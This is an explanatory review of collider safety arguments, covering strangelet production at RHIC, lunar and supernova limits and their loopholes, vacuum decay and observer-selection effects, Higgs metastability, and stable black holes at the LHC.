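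A more speculative process called strangeness distillation might be more likely to produce strangelets. If the collision produced a hot soup of free quarks that cooled by evaporating from its surface, the escaping particles might carry away strange antiquarks and leave strange quarks behind. The panel rejected this because measurements at CERN indicated that the soup expands rapidly instead of evaporating slowly.

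### When the probabilities can be multiplied

It is tempting to turn a list like this into a single number. If each of the four conditions had a one in 100 chance of being true, the product would be one in 100 million. But that is right only if the conditions are independent. In general, each probability after the first has to assume that the earlier conditions are already true:

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

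Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that physicists badly misunderstand quark matter and that, if they do, bulk stability, long life and negative charge each have an even chance of being true. The probability of all three is then at least 0.01 × ½ × ½ × ½, or one in 800. Multiplying by a one in 100 chance of production gives one in 80,000, more than a thousand times the naive answer. These numbers are invented, but one mistaken theory could undermine several arguments at once.

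Busza and colleagues said that a catastrophe would require "several independent, robust theoretical arguments to be wrong simultaneously". Yet for their arguments about binding, charge and size, they cite the same 1984 paper, which Jaffe, a panel member, wrote with Edward Farhi. They also cite other work, but much of it uses similar models. The production argument is more independent because it relies mainly on collision data.

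Dependence between conditions can also reduce the risk. The gluon forces that might make a strangelet negatively charged also make strange matter less stable, so meeting one condition makes the other less likely. Likewise, a larger strangelet should live longer but is much harder to make. The panel gave a number for production and described the other three conditions in words. It sensibly did not multiply the four together.

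It also noted that growth might stop if the strangelet reached a size at which it was stable and positively charged, had no stable size within reach, or broke up from the energy it released. Nobody could model these possibilities well, so the panel did not count them as evidence of safety.

### Evidence from the Moon

The Moon's survival is a check that depends less on theories of quark matter. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays directly strike its rocks, which contain iron. About 5 × 10¹² iron nuclei with at least 10 billion electronvolts (GeV) per nucleon hit the Moon every second. The panel assumed that iron makes up 1.2 per cent of the atoms in lunar soil, based on the lowest value from six Apollo landing sites. Multiplying the two gives 6 × 10¹⁰ iron-iron collisions a second, or about 10²⁸ over 5 billion years. That is 50,000 trillion times the number of gold collisions planned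 at RHIC.

Two differences make the comparison much weaker. An energy of 10 GeV per nucleon matches the AGS, but a cosmic ray needs about 20,000 GeV per nucleon to match RHIC. RHIC also collides gold, and nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer in cosmic rays than iron.

A strangelet made on the Moon would also fly forward into the rock and might break up before it stopped, whereas one made in a collider would be almost at rest. By the panel's formula, a negatively charged strangelet of 20 nucleons has about a 17 per cent chance of surviving if it starts at a tenth of the speed of light. At three-tenths of the speed of light, the chance falls to about one in 20 million.

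The panel therefore had to guess how fast new strangelets would move. In 1999 it assumed that one in ten million would survive on the Moon. In its revised 2000 report it used one in a million, after allowing for some breaking up at RHIC too. The table gives the resulting limits on the chance that RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet in its planned lifetime. The 1999 limits follow from the panel's calculation of how many strangelets the Moon would have received if RHIC were going to make exactly one.

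| Lunar collisions taken as equivalent to RHIC's | Number in 5 billion years | Limit implied in 1999 | Limit stated in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | none | none |

The panel preferred the top row because it expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron heavy enough to count. Both judgements are reasonable, but they come from theory. A reader who accepts only collisions like RHIC's gets no limit, even though the Moon has undergone about a million gold-iron collisions at that energy for every gold-gold collision planned at RHIC.

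### Evidence from exploding stars

Dar and colleagues started with the worst case for the Moon argument, in which collisions make strangelets only at rest relative to the two nuclei together. Every strangelet made on the Moon would then be moving fast and would break up, while every one made at RHIC would be slow. So they looked for a natural collider, and found one in the rare cases where two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy meet head-on in space. They counted only nuclei as heavy as lead, and only energies at or above RHIC's. Their calculation, with *p* as the probability that one such collision makes a slow strangelet, goes as follows:

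1. Over 10 billion years, these collisions would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × *p* strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
2. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of thin gas, so it would start with about 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets.
3. A strangelet that consumed a star would release about a hundred times the energy that a supernova puts into motion and light, so astronomers would notice.
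4. In a galaxy of 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, such explosions would occur about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* times a year.
5. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. If at most half that number could be strangelet explosions that everyone had overlooked, *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹.

Over RHIC's planned lifetime, that limit becomes 2 × 10⁻⁸. If strangelets instead consumed stars slowly, the stars would shine too brightly. In the most pessimistic version of that case, the limit is a hundred times weaker.

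This matches RHIC much better than the Moon does, since it involves heavy nuclei, high energies and slow products. But it depends on a longer chain of assumptions about what happens to a strangelet between its creation and the death of a star.

### Kent's loopholes

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for weak assumptions in both arguments. He wrote explicitly as a devil's advocate and did not claim that the risk was too high. He pointed out that physicists usually ignore a hypothesis with a 1 per cent chance of being right, which is sensible in ordinary research but not when the hypothesis is that an experiment will destroy the Earth.

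Kent's main objection to the Moon argument was that iron might not be a good substitute for gold. Busza and colleagues had called the pattern of strangelet speeds needed to defeat the lunar limits "bizarre". Kent replied that no such pattern was necessary. If only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make dangerous strangelets at an appreciable rate, the lunar limits disappear even at the strangelet speeds the panel assumed. This seems right, and his scenario is less contrived than the one the panel had attacked. A gold-gold collision involves 394 nucleons and an iron-iron collision only 112, which could matter for making a lump of 20 or more.

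The supernova argument assumed that a strangelet moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light would survive collisions with hydrogen in space. Dar and colleagues based that speed on how tightly ordinary nuclei are bound. Kent thought this was the weakest point in their argument, because the limit depends on the cube of the speed. If strangelets broke up above a hundredth of the speed of light, the limit for RHIC would be a thousand times weaker, or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

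Strangelets might also be short-lived. One that lasted between about a millionth of a second and a million years could come to rest near RHIC and start growing, while almost all of those made in space would decay before a star formed. Wagner and Kent both raised this in letters to the panel, and the revised report accepted that such lifetimes would invalidate the supernova limit. Busza and colleagues answered that even a ten-millionth of a second was near the top of their lifetime estimates for strangelets that decay by shedding nucleons, and that the longer-lived ones would be harder to make.

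Kent added that absorbing hydrogen in space might turn a strangelet into something harmless, even if heavier nuclei on Earth would make it grow. The recoil from its decays might also speed it up until it broke apart.

The Moon argument still applies to short-lived strangelets, because one that is slow enough could start growing in lunar rock as quickly as on Earth. Both arguments would fail only if strangelets were short-lived and also either moved fast on the Moon or could be made only from very heavy nuclei. The two arguments together are therefore stronger than either alone, but nobody could say how much stronger without estimating the probability of each loophole, which neither group had done.

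Kent also thought that both groups had dismissed positive strangelets too quickly. A positive strangelet would be harmless in a detector wall, but in the Sun's interior the pressure could force nuclei into it despite the electrical repulsion. Somebody would have to send it there, perhaps by reusing contaminated detector parts in a solar probe. Kent considered this a small danger that deserved careful handling. He noted that the supernova argument also covers positive strangelets, with the same loopholes, but that the Moon argument does not, because a positive strangelet would have left the Moon unharmed.

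### What changed between the two reports

The revised report, published in May 2000, reached the same conclusion as the first but relied on different evidence. In 1999, Busza and colleagues wrote that even a worst-case analysis would "decisively rule out" dangerous strangelets. In 2000 they acknowledged that, under worst-case assumptions, "there is no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They now said the evidence from the Moon and stars was not central to their case.

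Earlier searches at the AGS accelerator had found fewer than one strangelet in 10⁹ collisions. The first report presented this as relevant to RHIC's safety, but the revision said that such limits could not show RHIC was safe. At a rate of one in 10⁹, RHIC would still make 200 strangelets in its planned lifetime.

In the most embarrassing passage of the first report, the panel wrote that the cases in the middle rows of the table left "a comfortable margin of error". Johnson gives the limit as 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000, and calls the wording astonishing. The figures in the version posted in October 1999 imply somewhat stronger limits of one in 10,000 and one in 50,000, which few people would find comfortable either.

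The wording came from a mistake about what the margin measured. The first report compared its limits with a probability per collision of 5 × 10⁻¹², which it called "the value required for the safety of RHIC". At that value, RHIC would make an average of one dangerous strangelet over its planned lifetime, with about a 63 per cent chance of making at least one. A limit 10,000 times lower would still allow a chance of up to about 1 in 10,000. The revision dropped the phrase, stated its limits as probabilities and declined to say what level would be acceptable.

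Busza and colleagues also replied to their critics, correctly, that showing how strangelets might evade a limit does not make strangelets more likely. If gold behaves differently from iron, the Moon stops being informative, but that is no reason to expect a disaster. Still, the panel had offered the Moon as evidence that did not depend on theory, and without it a reader has to trust the theory more. The theoretical case was good in 2000, mainly because strangelets looked so hard to produce, but it had less support than the first report had claimed.

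### Later evidence

Later that year, Jes Madsen of the University of Aarhus strengthened the argument about charge. Wong's *The Safety of Strangelets* reports Madsen's finding that medium-sized strangelets must be positively charged. Strange quarks are scarce near a strangelet's surface, which adds positive charge, and in medium-sized lumps this outweighs any negative charge in the interior. A small negative strangelet would therefore become positive as it grew, and then stop growing. Madsen's result depends on the same general kind of quark model as the earlier arguments, so it is not fully independent of them.

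RHIC then tested the production argument directly. Its STAR experiment searched 61 million of the most head-on gold collisions for strangelets and reported in 2007 that it had found none. The search could have missed strangelets produced in fewer than about one in ten million collisions, so it could not establish safety by itself. STAR's measurements of ordinary light nuclei are more informative. At RHIC's full energy, each additional nucleon made a nucleus roughly 1,000 times rarer, compared with about 50 times at the AGS. This agrees with the panel's prediction that large clusters would be harder to form at higher energies.

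Sandweiss and Madsen were also part of a team that searched lunar soil for strangelets. In 2009 the team reported finding none in the range of masses and charges it could test. The team was looking for positively charged strangelets, which the Moon's survival does not rule out.

The LHC's lead collisions needed a new argument, because the supernova limit gets weaker at higher energies. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller at the LHC, which works out to a limit of roughly one in 10,000 per year of running. They suggested ways to improve this limit, such as counting iron collisions as well as lead, the substitution Kent questioned. By 2008, Ellis and colleagues could use RHIC's results instead. Particle production at RHIC agreed well with the hot-gas model, which predicts even fewer strangelets at the LHC. The LHC's ALICE experiment later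 found that each additional nucleon made a nucleus about 300 times rarer in lead collisions, still a much steeper fall than at the AGS.

RHIC made its last collisions in February 2026, and Brookhaven is replacing it with the Electron-Ion Collider. After upgrades, RHIC had run its gold beams at more than 40 times the design luminosity, and it probably made more than the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions the panel had assumed. The limits on risk per collision still applied, but the limits for RHIC's lifetime needed to rise in proportion to the number of collisions. The increase hardly matters for an estimate like 2 × 10⁻³⁵, but it would matter for a limit of one in 100,000.

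## Using cosmic rays as evidence against vacuum decay

The cosmic-ray limits on strangelets depended on what happened after the collision, because a strangelet moving too fast would break up harmlessly. In vacuum decay, by contrast, a bubble of new vacuum would grow whether it started at rest in a detector or at nearly the speed of light in another galaxy. Every sufficiently violent collision therefore counts as a test, provided a bubble from it could have reached us by now. This makes vacuum decay better suited to an argument from natural precedent than any other feared event. But the argument relies mainly on the fact that we are still here, which is weaker evidence than it seems.

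### How empty space could decay

In physics, the vacuum is the state that the fields filling space settle into when no particles are present. Busza and colleagues compare it to water, which can be liquid or solid. A field settles at a low point of its energy, but there may be several such points, separated by barriers, and ours need not be the lowest. Hut and Rees suggested that the Universe might have become stuck in a higher-energy state as it cooled after the Big Bang, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Physicists call such a state metastable.

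Decay would start with a small bubble of lower-energy vacuum. Its interior releases energy, but its wall costs energy. If *ε* is the energy released per unit of volume and *σ* is the cost per unit of wall area, a bubble of radius *R* has a total energy of

*E* = 4π*R*²*σ* − (4/3)π*R*³*ε*.

A small bubble shrinks and disappears because enlarging its wall takes more energy than the growth releases. Once the radius passes 2*σ*/*ε*, growth releases more energy than it takes, and the bubble expands by itself, soon at close to the speed of light. Hut explains that the particles that make up all known matter would have different properties inside the bubble.

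Nobody could observe vacuum decay from outside the bubble. Suppose a bubble had formed 99 million years ago in a galaxy 100 million light years away. The galaxy would still look intact today, because the light from its destruction would need another million years to reach Earth. The bubble's wall would follow almost directly behind that light, so it would kill people on Earth at about the time they could first detect the decay.

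### The calculation

The only observation available to the physicists who reviewed RHIC was therefore that no bubble had yet arrived. It was evidence about every collision in our past light cone, meaning all the places and times from which light could have reached us by now.

It was unclear whether the energy of two colliding particles or the amount of matter heated at once would be more likely to trigger vacuum decay. Collisions between large nuclei heat much more matter. Hut and Rees counted collisions between single particles, and found about 10⁵ cosmic-ray collisions in our past light cone at 10¹¹ GeV or more, seven million times the LHC's energy. Busza and colleagues also credit them with a count for heavy nuclei, but Hut says he added that in a talk at Brookhaven later in 1983.

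The RHIC panel updated the heavy-nucleus count. For nuclei with *A* nucleons and an energy of at least *E* per nucleon, it put the number of collisions at

*N* ≈ 10⁴⁷ × (abundance relative to iron)² × (56/*A*)²·⁷ × (100 GeV/*E*)³·⁴.

For iron at RHIC's energy, every factor after the first equals 1, so the answer is 10⁴⁷. A rough check gives about the same number. The panel estimates that iron nuclei of this energy collide almost exactly head-on about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁹ times a second in each cubic centimetre of a galaxy. The disc of a galaxy like ours has a volume of roughly 10⁶⁷ cubic centimetres, and Ellis and colleagues count about 10¹¹ such galaxies in the visible Universe. Over ten billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, that makes about 10⁴⁷ collisions. This total includes some collisions too recent for their effects to have reached us, but leaves out all the less symmetrical ones.

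The limit for RHIC then takes three steps:

1. If each collision has a probability *p* of triggering a decay, the expected number of decays in our past light cone is 10⁴⁷ × *p*.
2. None has reached us, so *p* is probably not much more than 10⁻⁴⁷.
3. RHIC planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so its total risk is at most about 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

The second step is slightly imprecise. If *p* were exactly 10⁻⁴⁷, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no decay, and a 95 per cent confidence limit would be three times as high.

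A sceptic could object, as Kent did about strangelets, that evidence from iron collisions may not apply to gold. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer in cosmic rays than iron, and a collision needs two of them, so the count falls by a factor of 10¹⁰, to 10³⁷. Dividing 2 × 10¹¹ by 10³⁷ gives the panel's gold-only limit of 2 × 10⁻²⁶. The panel seems to have left out the factor (56/*A*)²·⁷ from its own formula. For gold (*A* = 197) this factor is about 0.03, which raises the limit to 6 × 10⁻²⁵. The panel also had to extrapolate the abundance of such heavy nuclei from measurements at lower energies. A thirtyfold error would have mattered for strangelets, where some limits were as weak as one in 100,000, but here the margin is so large that it makes no practical difference.

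For the LHC, Ellis and colleagues counted cosmic rays striking stars. The Sun alone has undergone the equivalent of about 10⁹ LHC programmes. With 10¹¹ stars in each of 10¹¹ galaxies, the total is about 10³¹ programmes, and the same division gives a limit of 10⁻³¹ for the whole LHC programme.

The argument is weakest at the highest energies. A record of 10⁵ harmless collisions shows only that the risk from the next one is below about one in 100,000, which would offer little reassurance about a machine that made billions of collisions at 10¹¹ GeV. Hut and Rees could call the risk "completely negligible" because no foreseeable accelerator comes near that energy.

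### Why survival is weak evidence

All these limits assume that if decays were common, we would have noticed. But if a decay had reached the Earth, nobody would be here to count collisions. This is observer selection, the bias that arises because people can only observe histories in which they survived. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that this bias gives people "a false sense of security".

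Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that the Earth's survival alone does not rule out vacuum decay, even at a rate that typically destroys any given region of space within 10,000 years. At that rate almost every region would be gone, but in a large enough Universe a few would survive by luck. Any observer will find that their own region has survived, whether vacuum decay happens at that rate or never happens. The observation is equally probable in both cases, so it doesn't favor either one.

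Vacuum decay differs from most other feared events because no one could observe what it had destroyed. Most of the others would leave evidence that people could live to see. If strangelets or black holes had consumed Mercury or Neptune, life on Earth could have continued, and the planet's mass would still affect the orbits of the others. None of the planets has been consumed in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers also know of many stars more than 10 billion years old. The evidence from the Moon and from supernovae also concerns events that people could have survived to see.

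### Using the date of the Earth's formation

Tegmark and Bostrom based their argument on when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, rather than on its survival. If catastrophes were frequent, most planets that formed late would have been destroyed before observers evolved on them, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early.

Suppose, for example, that equal numbers of habitable planets form 3, 5, 7 and 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and that intelligent life takes another 5 billion years to appear on each. If catastrophes strike a region on average once every *τ* years, the region's chance of surviving for a time *t* is e^(−*t*/*τ*). If *τ* is one billion years, each extra two billion years multiplies the chance of survival by e⁻², or about 0.135. The table gives the share of inhabited planets that would have formed at each date.

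| Formed after the Big Bang | No catastrophes | One per 10 billion years | One per billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion years | 25% | 33% | 86% |
| 5 billion years | 25% | 27% | 12% |
| 7 billion years | 25% | 22% | 1.6% |
| 9 billion years | 25% | 18% | 0.2% |

Every one of these civilisations could say that it had survived. But if catastrophes came once per billion years, only about one in 500 would be on a planet that formed as late as ours. We live on such a planet, so either we are very unusual or catastrophes are rarer than once per billion years.

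Tegmark and Bostrom started with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time, based on simulations of how stars built up heavy elements and how often supernovae and gamma-ray bursts would have sterilised planets. They multiplied this distribution by e^(−*t*/*τ*) and calculated how often an observer would find that their planet formed as late as the Earth did. They could rule out an average interval *τ* shorter than 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, 1.6 billion with 99 per cent and 1.1 billion with 99.9 per cent. They did not need to know how long intelligence takes to evolve. If that delay follows the same pattern on early and late planets, it reduces the survivors among both by the same proportion and cancels out.

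The result is an upper limit, so the true rate could be far lower, or zero. BioEd Online instead reported the much more alarming claim that one habitable planet is sterilised every 1.1 billion years.

Tegmark and Bostrom applied the limit to colliders using the RHIC report's estimate that nature would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would. Dividing the limit of one event per 10⁹ years by 1,000 gives an accelerator risk of at most 10⁻¹² a year.

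Most of the large difference between this figure and 2 × 10⁻³⁶ comes from the deliberately low ratio of 1,000. One can instead combine the new limit with the panel's count of collisions. At one event per 1.1 billion years, about 12 events would be expected over the Universe's 13.7 billion years. Dividing by 10⁴⁷ iron collisions gives a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision, or 2.5 × 10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's planned lifetime. If the argument from formation dates is sound, correcting for observer selection weakens the original limit by only about a factor of ten.

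The limit may also be stronger than the simple calculation suggests. The physicist Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out to Tegmark and Bostrom that our past light cone grows in both volume and duration, roughly as the fourth power of the Universe's age. At a constant rate of bubble formation, doubling the age would multiply the expected number of bubbles by sixteen. Planets that formed late would then be even less likely to survive, so the Earth's late formation would be stronger evidence of a low rate.

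A critic could mainly reject the assumption that we are typical observers, so that our date of birth is like a random draw from all the dates at which observers live. Philosophers disagree about when such reasoning is legitimate. Some think that our existence already favours theories with more observers, which would restore much of survival's force as evidence against frequent decay. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) takes a position close to Tegmark and Bostrom's, that observations can never absolutely rule out a decaying universe, but observers who live late enough have strong statistical evidence against rapid decay. Kent posted a response, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, in December 2005 but then withdrew it, promising a revised version.

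### What the repaired argument covers

Tegmark and Bostrom's limit applies to natural events that permanently sterilise a planet, including spontaneous vacuum decay. It does not cover natural disasters that a planet could recover from, or dangers that arise only when a civilisation has certain technology. They give engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology as examples of such dangers. A civilisation that formed late and then destroyed itself would fit their data.

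The cosmic-ray limit applies to a collider only because nature makes equivalent collisions more often. It does not cover an experiment with no natural equivalent, even if the feared event is the same. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) estimates that a decay would need about 1,000 Higgs bosons in the same place, which an energetic collision would almost never produce. But it also speculates about arranging this deliberately, with an incoming wave of Higgs bosons. Cosmic rays collide at random, so they have never tested anything like that. *Destroying the universe*, an internet forum essay, puts the chance that even a galaxy-wide civilisation could trigger decay on purpose at about 25 per cent, and considers it very unlikely with the resources of the solar system. Those odds are one person's guess, but the distinction between random collisions and a deliberate arrangement is important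 for any review that relies on natural precedent.

### How CERN used the argument

Three years after the *Nature* article, Ellis and colleagues still argued that bubbles from cosmic-ray collisions would have consumed large parts of the visible Universe billions of years ago, so its continued existence shows that such bubbles do not form. CERN's public safety page claims that no bubble has formed anywhere in the visible Universe, which nobody can know, since one could be on its way to us. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's statement that a bubble would have had visible effects "even in distant galaxies" is wrong for the same reason. These errors don't make the LHC dangerous, because the repaired argument also works at its energies, but CERN's reviewers endorsed a flawed version when a better one was available.

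There is also some confusion about which CERN report dealt with vacuum bubbles. Ellis and colleagues cite the 2003 review as having already ruled them out. In *A hole in the LHC's vacuum bubble safety argument* on Physics Forums, LHCSafetyReview objected that the review covers only strangelets, black holes and monopoles and never mentions vacuum bubbles.

This appears to be correct. The Scientific Policy Committee lists four dangers that the RHIC panel and the 2003 group considered between them, but describes only strangelets and black holes as "discussed in both reports". The RHIC panel discussed vacuum decay, so by the committee's account Blaizot and colleagues did not discuss it in 2003, despite the later citation. As others on the forum replied, the cosmic-ray argument covers the LHC whether or not the 2003 group wrote it down. Still, a reader who trusted the citation would think that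 CERN had examined vacuum decay twice, when it had probably done so once, in a few paragraphs.

### Whether our vacuum is metastable

When Hut and Rees wrote, metastability was a general possibility in many theories. Since CERN discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists have been able to ask whether a specific field makes our vacuum metastable. The Higgs field has a value everywhere in space and gives particles such as electrons and quarks their mass. Its energy at very large values depends mainly on a number called the quartic coupling. This coupling changes with energy, and the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, pushes it down. Our vacuum is stable if the coupling stays positive, but if it becomes negative, there is a lower-energy state at large field values and ours is metastable.

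According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (Baer and Barger, 2026), the Higgs self-coupling becomes negative at around 10¹⁰ GeV if no undiscovered particles affect it. Our vacuum would then be metastable, with a lifetime much longer than the age of the Universe. It would be completely stable only if the top quark's mass were below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. The LHC's two main detectors together measure 172.52 ± 0.33 GeV, though converting this into the kind of mass used in the stability calculation adds some uncertainty. Two other values, a worldwide average and a measurement by one of those detectors, lie within about one standard deviation of the limit, while a third lies about 2.6 standard deviations above it.

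Metastability is therefore more likely than stability, but the question is still open. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) also concludes that present measurements can't rule out stability. A future electron-positron collider could measure the top quark's mass to within a few hundredths of a GeV. That alone would not settle the question, because the stability limit is itself uncertain by 0.42 GeV.

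If the instability lies near 10¹⁰ GeV, it is at about 700,000 times the LHC's collision energy of 14 TeV. New particles could change this. *Higgs Criticality and the Metastability Bound* (2025) describes models in which the instability begins at around one TeV, well within the LHC's range. In such a model, a reviewer could no longer rely on this gap for reassurance, but the cosmic-ray argument would still apply.

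Strumia calculates that even a collision with enough energy would be very unlikely to start vacuum decay. Two colliding particles would have to turn their energy into about 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons, and the probability falls exponentially with that number. If the exponent were exactly 1,000, the probability would be about 10⁻⁴³⁴. He finds that decay is no more likely to happen through collisions than spontaneously. He also argues that reviewers have greatly undercounted natural collisions, because they included those in open space but left out those where cosmic rays are produced, which are probably tens of orders of magnitude more numerous. His finding that collisions don't make decay more likely is especially useful because it doesn't rely on our survival as evidence, although it assumes that physicists have the right description of the Higgs field.

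### Whether small black holes could trigger decay

A black hole might make decay easier by giving a bubble something to form around, as a speck of dust does for a raindrop. Small black holes are the most worrying because Stephen Hawking showed that black holes should emit radiation, and smaller ones should be hotter. *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which black holes left over from the early Universe, with masses up to a billion times the Planck mass (on the order of ten kilograms), could destabilise the vacuum before they evaporated. Some physicists reasoned that since the Universe is still here, either such black holes never existed or our vacuum is not metastable. This is another argument from survival, so observer selection weakens it too.

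Recent work mostly suggests the danger is smaller than previously thought. *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay* finds that fast-growing bubbles around small black holes radiate away so much energy that they slow down before runaway decay can begin. That result comes from simplified models of the field, so it may not apply to the Higgs field. *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) finds that a black hole formed by collapse raises the chance of decay only slightly, and that for very small ones the chance returns to its value in empty space. However, *Vacuum Decay and Baryogenesis Associated with Primordial Black Holes at Finite Temperature* (2026) finds that a black hole about the size of the bubble may significantly increase the chance of decay in the hot early Universe.

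The dispute matters less for a collider than it might seem. If LHC collisions could make black holes that triggered vacuum decay, cosmic rays of the same energy would make them too, and the resulting bubbles would spread no matter how fast the black holes were moving.

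## Closing a gap in the cosmic-ray argument for black holes at the LHC

Unlike a bubble of new vacuum, a black hole can consume the Earth only if it stays inside the planet. A tiny neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it passed straight through, but a few of those made by the LHC's head-on beams might be slow enough to stay, and the Earth's survival does not show that those would be harmless. In 2008, a few months before the LHC started up, two physicists repaired the argument by pointing to stars dense enough to stop even the fast black holes.

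### Why the LHC might make black holes

In Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC can't make black holes, because gravity between two particles becomes as strong as the other forces only at the Planck energy. That energy is about 10¹⁶ TeV, nearly a thousand trillion times the LHC's 14 TeV.

In the late 1990s, theorists suggested that space might have extra dimensions, too small to notice, into which gravity spreads but the other forces do not. At distances shorter than the size of these dimensions, gravity would strengthen much faster as two objects approached. The force varies as 1/*r*^(*D*−2), where *D* is the total number of dimensions, including time. Halving the distance therefore makes gravity four times stronger in the familiar four dimensions and 16 times stronger in six. The true Planck energy could then be as low as 1 TeV, within the LHC's reach. *Astrophysical Production of Microscopic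 Black Holes in a Low Planck-scale World* traces the idea of making black holes at colliders to papers from 2001 and 2002.

At first nobody treated this as a safety problem. According to *Probing the Improbable* (2008), the theory papers all assumed that the black holes would evaporate immediately by Hawking radiation. But one of them also proposed using colliders to test whether Hawking was right, and critics began to question relying on a theory that still needed testing.

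A black hole made at the LHC is expected to last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, less time than light takes to cross a proton. Quantum mechanics also gives a more general reason to expect it to decay. A heavy object breaks up into lighter ones unless a conserved quantity, such as electric charge, prevents it. A black hole made from two quarks has only the conserved quantities those quarks had, so it should be able to turn back into ordinary particles.

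No experiment has observed Hawking radiation from a black hole, and Hawking's original derivation used assumptions that physicists no longer accept. William Unruh, who had explored ways the effect might fail, concluded in 2007 that "despite the shaky derivation, the effect is almost certainly right". Most physicists agree, but the argument was still theoretical.

### Fast black holes and slow ones

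Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed this gap in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). Giddings, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, had co-written one of the original papers on collider black holes, and Mangano was at CERN. They assumed that Hawking radiation does not exist and examined what would happen.

A 14 TeV black hole made by a cosmic ray hitting a stationary proton would have more than 7,000 times its rest energy. A neutral black hole interacts only through gravity, and one this small would hit roughly one particle while passing through the Earth. Slowing it down would take about 3 million kilometres of rock, over 200 times the Earth's diameter. The Sun could not stop it either. Counting head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space, as Dar and colleagues did for strangelets, doesn't help because the black holes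 would leave the galaxy.

Most black holes from the LHC would also escape. The colliding quarks rarely have equal momentum, so the black hole usually moves much faster than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres per second. Giddings and Mangano estimated that, in eight dimensions, the Earth would trap about one 4 TeV black hole in 1,750 and one 10 TeV black hole in 50,000. For masses above about 7 TeV, they expected fewer than one trapped black hole over the LHC's planned lifetime, but a single one could be enough to endanger the Earth.

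### Charged black holes

A black hole made from two quarks would usually be electrically charged. Physicists understand well how matter slows a charged object, whatever the object is made of. The Earth would stop a black hole with the charge of a single proton if its mass was below about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop one with a mass well above 100 TeV. As Ellis and colleagues point out, if the LHC could make stable charged black holes, billions of them would already have collected inside the Earth and the Sun.

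This argument fails if the black holes lose their charge quickly, as theory predicts. The strong electric field around a small charged black hole should create pairs of particles, one of which cancels the charge. But this process, the Schwinger mechanism, depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so a dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge while somehow failing to evaporate.

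Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge through the Schwinger mechanism but do not evaporate through Hawking radiation. They still took the possibility seriously because Hawking radiation depends on the black hole's horizon, the surface from which nothing can return, while the Schwinger mechanism works outside it. Some unknown fact about horizons might therefore prevent Hawking radiation but not the loss of charge. The rest of their paper deals with black holes that are neutral and stable.

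### How fast a trapped black hole would grow

The growth rate of a black hole inside the Earth depends on how far beyond its horizon its gravity can pull in matter. 4gravitons' *LHC Black Hole Reassurance* (2024) describes a model in which a black hole falls through the Earth and absorbs only what crosses its horizon. The result is very reassuring, since the black hole would not double in size before the stars burned out. 4gravitons later realised that this model was too simple because it left out the matter pulled in from outside the horizon.

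In Giddings and Mangano's model, the mass gained per second is

π × *r*² × *ρ* × *v*,

where *r* is the distance from which the black hole can capture matter, *ρ* is the density of the matter and *v* is the speed at which the two meet. While *r* is smaller than an atom, the black hole has to pull each nucleus away from the electrical forces holding it in place. Once *r* is larger, whole atoms flow in like a fluid, at a rate limited by the speed of sound.

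To get the fastest possible growth, they treated the Earth's interior as a frictionless fluid and assumed the black hole absorbed everything it captured. They also ignored any radiation that might push matter away.

The result depends mainly on the size of the extra dimensions. While the black hole's reach is shorter than that size, it pulls in matter through the much stronger short-range gravity. Once its reach exceeds that size, it pulls in more distant matter only through ordinary gravity, which is extremely weak for such a light object. The table gives the sizes for a Planck energy of 1 TeV. In a theory with five dimensions, the extra dimension must be strongly curved, or "warped", because otherwise it would be so large that people would have noticed it.

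| Total dimensions | Size of the extra dimensions | Shortest growth time in the Earth | Longest survival of a dense star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (warped) | Up to about 0.02 mm | About 300,000 years | White dwarf: a few thousand years |
| 6 | 0.5 mm | Tens of thousands of years | White dwarf: a few thousand years |
| 7 | 4 millionths of a mm | 6 to 94 billion years | White dwarf: about 80 million years |
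| 8 to 11 | At most a hundred-millionth of a mm | Over 100 billion years | Neutron star: about 10 million years once a black hole is inside |

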